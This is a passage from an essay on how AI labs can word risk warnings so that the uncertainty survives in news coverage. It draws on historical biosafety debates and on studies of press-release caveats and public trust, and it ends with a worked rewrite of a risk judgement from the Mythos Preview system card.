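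The H5N1 case suggests that commercial interest is only part of the problem. Fouchier had no product to sell, yet his early descriptions were at least as dramatic as anything in Anthropic's launch material. Scientists can also want attention, credit or publication, and any of these can affect how they describe a finding. Having someone other than the company that sells the model issue the warning would therefore remove one reason to exaggerate but leave others.

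Outside testing did the most to settle the argument about recombinant DNA. Anderson and a colleague brought evidence to Asilomar that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* passed on its genes poorly in the gut. They could gather it because the strain was available to laboratories worldwide and they needed nobody's permission. AI evaluators depend much more on the companies that build the models. The AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos Preview within weeks, but most of the model's critics could not. AI is easier to study in another way, because a lab that withholds a finished model can keep testing it, whereas the biologists had paused some of the experiments that would have shown how dangerous their work was.

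The biggest gap is in how much authority outside reviewers have. The NIH could make its rules a condition of funding, and the Cambridge city council turned its residents' recommendations into law. The NSABB could only advise, but it read the full papers and published its disagreements. METR conducted its investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, over a period that OpenAI had chosen. Its report was useful and critical, but a lab with this much control over an investigation could also decline to have one.

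The analogy is weakest on speed. The biologists' rules stayed largely unchanged for more than three years, which was long enough for experiments to test their fears. Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview two months after it. If a committee had taken as long to review Mythos Preview as the one in Cambridge took, the lab would have replaced the model before the committee reached its verdict.

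The dangers also differ in how much they change over time. A bacterial strain's ability to survive in the gut stays the same from year to year, but whether an AI model helps attackers more than defenders depends on who has it, which flaws people have already repaired and what other models can do by then. An AI lab could follow the 1974 letter closely by naming the evidence it was waiting for, and still find that the answer had changed by the time it obtained that evidence.

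## How can a warning keep its uncertainty when it is reported?

Journalists write the headlines about AI labs' warnings, but they start from text the labs wrote. Researchers at Cardiff University have tested whether more careful press releases about health lead to more careful news, and others have tested how readers respond to stated uncertainty. None of these studies used warnings from AI labs.

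### Does careful wording reach the news?

Adams and colleagues worked with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent them 312 press releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly chose which changes to suggest for each one:

- For 64 press releases, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, with words such as "may" or "linked to" for correlations.
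- For 79, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- For 80, they suggested both changes.
- For the remaining 89, they suggested only swapping an unimportant word, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The researchers suggested no changes where the wording was already suitable, and the press offices could reject any change. They then examined 2,257 news stories based on these press releases.

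The researchers compared the results in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compared the groups as they were originally assigned, even if a press office rejected the advice, which keeps the benefit of randomisation. The as-treated analysis compared press releases by their final wording, which is what journalists saw. But careful press releases may differ from careless ones in other ways, so the as-treated analysis cannot prove that the wording made the difference.

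| Outcome | Intended: change suggested | Intended: not suggested | As treated: wording present | As treated: wording absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| News included a statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |
| Press release with matched claims got coverage | 55% | 55% | 58–60% | 58–60% |
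| Press release with a statement about cause got coverage | 53% | 56% | 66% | 52% |

In the intention-to-treat analysis, only the small improvement in headlines was statistically significant. The trial had little chance of detecting other improvements, because many press offices were already writing carefully. Even in the groups that received no advice about their main claims, 82 per cent of those claims matched the evidence, compared with 91 per cent in the groups that did.

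The differences are much larger in the as-treated analysis, which compares press releases by the wording they actually used. For correlational studies, where the evidence supports only cautious claims, 56 per cent of news headlines were cautious when the press release was, compared with 23 per cent when it was not. Journalists almost never added an explicit caveat if the press release lacked one, and four in five stories left the caveat out when the press release included one. Cautious main claims survived more often, appearing in 64 per cent of stories about correlational studies. A lab's uncertainty is therefore more likely to be reported if it is part of the main claim than if it is in a separate warning.

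A larger study by Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, examined 996 press releases from universities and journals and found a similar pattern. When a press release qualified a causal claim, 46 per cent of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10 per cent when it did not. News outlets covered 63 per cent of the press releases with such caveats and 47 per cent of those without. The caveats may not have caused the extra coverage, but they evidently didn't deter journalists.

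Only about one in seven of these press releases contained a caveat, and Sumner and colleagues warn that if caveats became common, journalists might ignore them more often. A system card already contains many caveats, so adding more could make the important ones harder to find.

Press offices can change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from before and after the Cardiff team's widely discussed 2014 study. The share that overstated a causal claim fell from 28 per cent in the first half of 2014 to 13 per cent in the first half of 2015. It had been 19 per cent in 2011, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year, and the comparison cannot show that the publicity caused the fall.

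Overstatement in the news fell from 30 to 20 per cent, which could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues had reason to expect a smaller change in the news than in press releases, because journalists overstated about 15 per cent of findings even when the press release was careful. Halving the overstatement in press releases would therefore reduce it in the news by only about a quarter.

### How do readers respond to doubt?

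Labs may fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, tested this fear by giving 910 students news articles about cancer research with different amounts of uncertainty. The students found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when an article included more doubt and attributed it to the scientists who did the research, but not when the doubt came from outside scientists.

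*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a later replication with people recruited in shopping malls. This time, when the scientists responsible for the research hedged, the journalists' credibility improved but the scientists' did not. In a German study of long COVID, a scientist who hedged lost some trust, perhaps because the hedge described the result as "of limited significance", which casts doubt on the whole finding. Overall, the research suggests that hedging often does little harm to trust, but the evidence that hedging increases trust is weaker.

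How uncertainty is expressed also matters. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave people short texts containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some versions added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others added a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

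In the first experiment, trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 when it gave a range and 3.51 when it included the vague sentence. Across four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number but had no clear effect on trust in the people behind it, while the vague sentence reduced both. Small hedges such as "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers did not take them as signs of uncertainty.

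The researchers also tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw that the rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw no range did, but they trusted it about as much.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a statistic about COVID-19. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the source, but the range did not. In a British study of forecast deaths, a range did not significantly reduce trust. Neither way of expressing uncertainty increased trust in these studies, so labs should not expect to gain trust by stating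 their uncertainty.

Some readers react badly to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants saw range estimates as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

People who learn that a number is uncertain have good reason to rely on it less, so a fall in trust is not always a failure. A better test is whether they understand how much is known, and results on this are less encouraging. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, showed people in the United States and Norway summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In one comparison, 37 per cent of American participants understood how uncertain the benefit was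 when the summary explained this in plain language, compared with 21 per cent when it did not. In Norway the figures were 53 and 42 per cent.

Adding a margin of error also helped, but no more than 36 per cent of any group could choose the statement that correctly described the margin. Many readers miss uncertainty even when it is well explained, so a lab should test its summary on ordinary people before publishing it.

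Probability words are another problem because people interpret them differently. If a lab calls the chance of a catastrophe "very low", one reader may imagine one in a hundred and another one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, putting numbers beside such words can make people's interpretations more consistent.

### What can labs and reporters do?

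The most important caveat is the one whose omission would change what readers believe. It belongs in the headline and the first sentence, as part of the news. A reporter with room for only one caveat should keep it. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could have used the headline "We are adding safeguards before we know whether this model needs them".

Labs should put a number or range beside each important probability word and explain how they reached it. If a lab gives only "very low", reporters should ask how low, and tell readers if the lab would not say. Test figures should also be reported with the conditions of the test. "Three of ten attempts on an undefended practice network" is much harder to misread than "a 30 per cent success rate".

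Evidence and decisions should have separate sentences. OpenAI's decision to "treat" ChatGPT agent as High became, in some reports, a finding that the product was dangerous. The company could have written:

> We do not have definitive evidence that this model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. We are adding safeguards anyway, because our earlier models were already close to that level.

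A journalist could copy either sentence without presenting the precaution as a finding. Even when the two are separated, readers may treat the precaution itself as a sign of danger, as people did to a small extent in the mobile phone experiments.

Readers also need to know who has checked a claim and how. An outside group may have tested the model, inspected the lab's data or only read its report. When Anthropic announced thousands of serious software flaws in April 2026, it would have helped to say in the same sentence that the model itself had rated most of them.

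Labs have a reason to leave out disagreement among their reviewers. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants and found that portraying experts or evidence as in conflict never increased a message's credibility or support for it. Reporters should therefore ask whether any reviewer disagreed. They should also say how many did, because quoting one expert on each side can make a small minority look like half the field.

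A lab should state what would change its assessment. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 did this, but OpenAI did not when it withheld GPT-2, so outsiders could not tell what evidence would be enough for it to release the model. A reporter can ask what results would make the lab lift or tighten a restriction. If the lab has no answer, that is worth reporting too.

Finally, the lab should publish a dated follow-up that repeats the original claim and says whether it still holds. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card the day after publication and listed the changes at the front, including that it had removed a quotation from a different model. That is good practice for errors, but labs should also revisit risk judgements when nobody has made a mistake. Anthropic did some of this in May, when it published figures showing that the model had overestimated the severity of many flaws.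 News outlets can add such updates to their original articles, because people will keep finding those articles through search engines.

Experiments support the advice about headlines and numbers more directly than the rest, which comes mainly from seeing what went wrong in past coverage. Nobody appears to have tested all the advice together.

### Rewriting a judgement from the Mythos Preview card

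In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that the catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would "remain low (with substantial uncertainty)", even if it released the model to everyone. A short news item could report this as follows:

> **Anthropic rates risk of new bioweapons from Mythos AI as low, with substantial doubt**
>
> Anthropic believes its Mythos Preview model would pose a low risk of contributing to a catastrophe with new biological or chemical weapons, even if anyone could use it, but it calls its uncertainty substantial and gives no probability. In its tests, nobody using the model produced a plan without critical flaws, though the company is unsure how much the model could speed up experts' work. Outside groups also tested the model, but the risk judgement is Anthropic's own. The company is withholding the model from the public mainly because of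 its hacking ability.

The headline includes both "low" and "doubt" because "low" alone would sound like an all-clear, and a headline about doubt alone could easily become a danger claim. The headline also names Anthropic, so readers know whose judgement it is.

The word "new" has to stay because Anthropic rated known weapons separately. "Bioweapons" leaves out chemical weapons, but the first sentence mentions them, and the headline would seriously mislead few readers. The first sentence also states that no probability was given, which is better than inventing one or letting readers assume that "low" has an agreed meaning.

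The second sentence pairs the most reassuring result with an important gap in Anthropic's knowledge. This choice is open to criticism because Anthropic also reports in the card that Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts on a test of designing and modelling biological sequences. A reporter with room for a fourth sentence should add that result, since it points towards greater risk.

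The last sentence states who made the judgement and separates it from the decision to restrict the model. Without that separation, many readers would assume that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview because of bioweapons.

The item does not mention Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but admitted that under "a very literal reading" of its own policy, this model and many others already gave the relevant groups "significant help". Anthropic also said it would probably revise the wording. A reader would need to know all of this to understand a headline such as "Mythos stays below bioweapons threshold".

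The reporter would still have to ask what would change the judgement. Anthropic based its judgement partly on the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses, so progress in those areas would presumably raise the risk. But Anthropic did not say how much progress would change its view. Its next regular risk report would be a good time to ask again.

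### Would this work in practice?

One objection is that numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. The experiments on ranges mostly used official statistics, for which statisticians can calculate a margin of error. Labs have no comparable way to calculate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Readers may also not notice when a range is too narrow. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of their range, it made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was.

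When a lab estimates the probability of a harm, it should label the number as a judgement and show how far its reviewers disagreed. For example, it might write that their estimates ran from one in 50 to one in 10,000. A range that wide doesn't look like a measurement, and readers learn much more from it than from the word "low". If the reviewers have no basis for even a rough estimate, the lab should say so and leave the number out.

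Hedges can also protect a lab from blame. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine was less effective than a government representative had stated. Their trust fell less if the representative had been open about uncertainty. This rewards honest officials, but it would equally reward a lab that, to avoid criticism, hedged everything with statements such as "We cannot rule out a serious risk", which later events can't prove false.

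If a lab names the evidence that would change its mind and returns to the question on a set date, it gives up much of the protection that hedges give it, because outsiders can check whether it kept its word. Hedges also protect a lab less reliably in court than they may seem to, as California's use of OpenAI's past warnings shows.

The hardest objection to answer is that news outlets compete for attention and may ignore careful wording, or lose readers by keeping it. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed more than two million Twitter posts about scientific findings and found that people shared the less certain ones less often. In an experiment with 292 people, they also found that participants were less willing to share uncertain versions of ten messages. But the experiment compared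 extremes. In one message, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" an effect, while in the uncertain version it "suggests" a product "might potentially" have that effect. A single well-chosen hedge would probably put fewer people off.

These results are consistent with the Cardiff trial, which measured whether journalists covered a press release at all. Large AI labs have even less reason than universities to fear losing coverage, since journalists will report on a major new model however carefully the lab describes it. Outlets that compete to have their version of the story shared face more pressure to sound certain. But the effect on Twitter was small. A post that was one standard deviation less certain than its user's average received about 4 per cent fewer shares.
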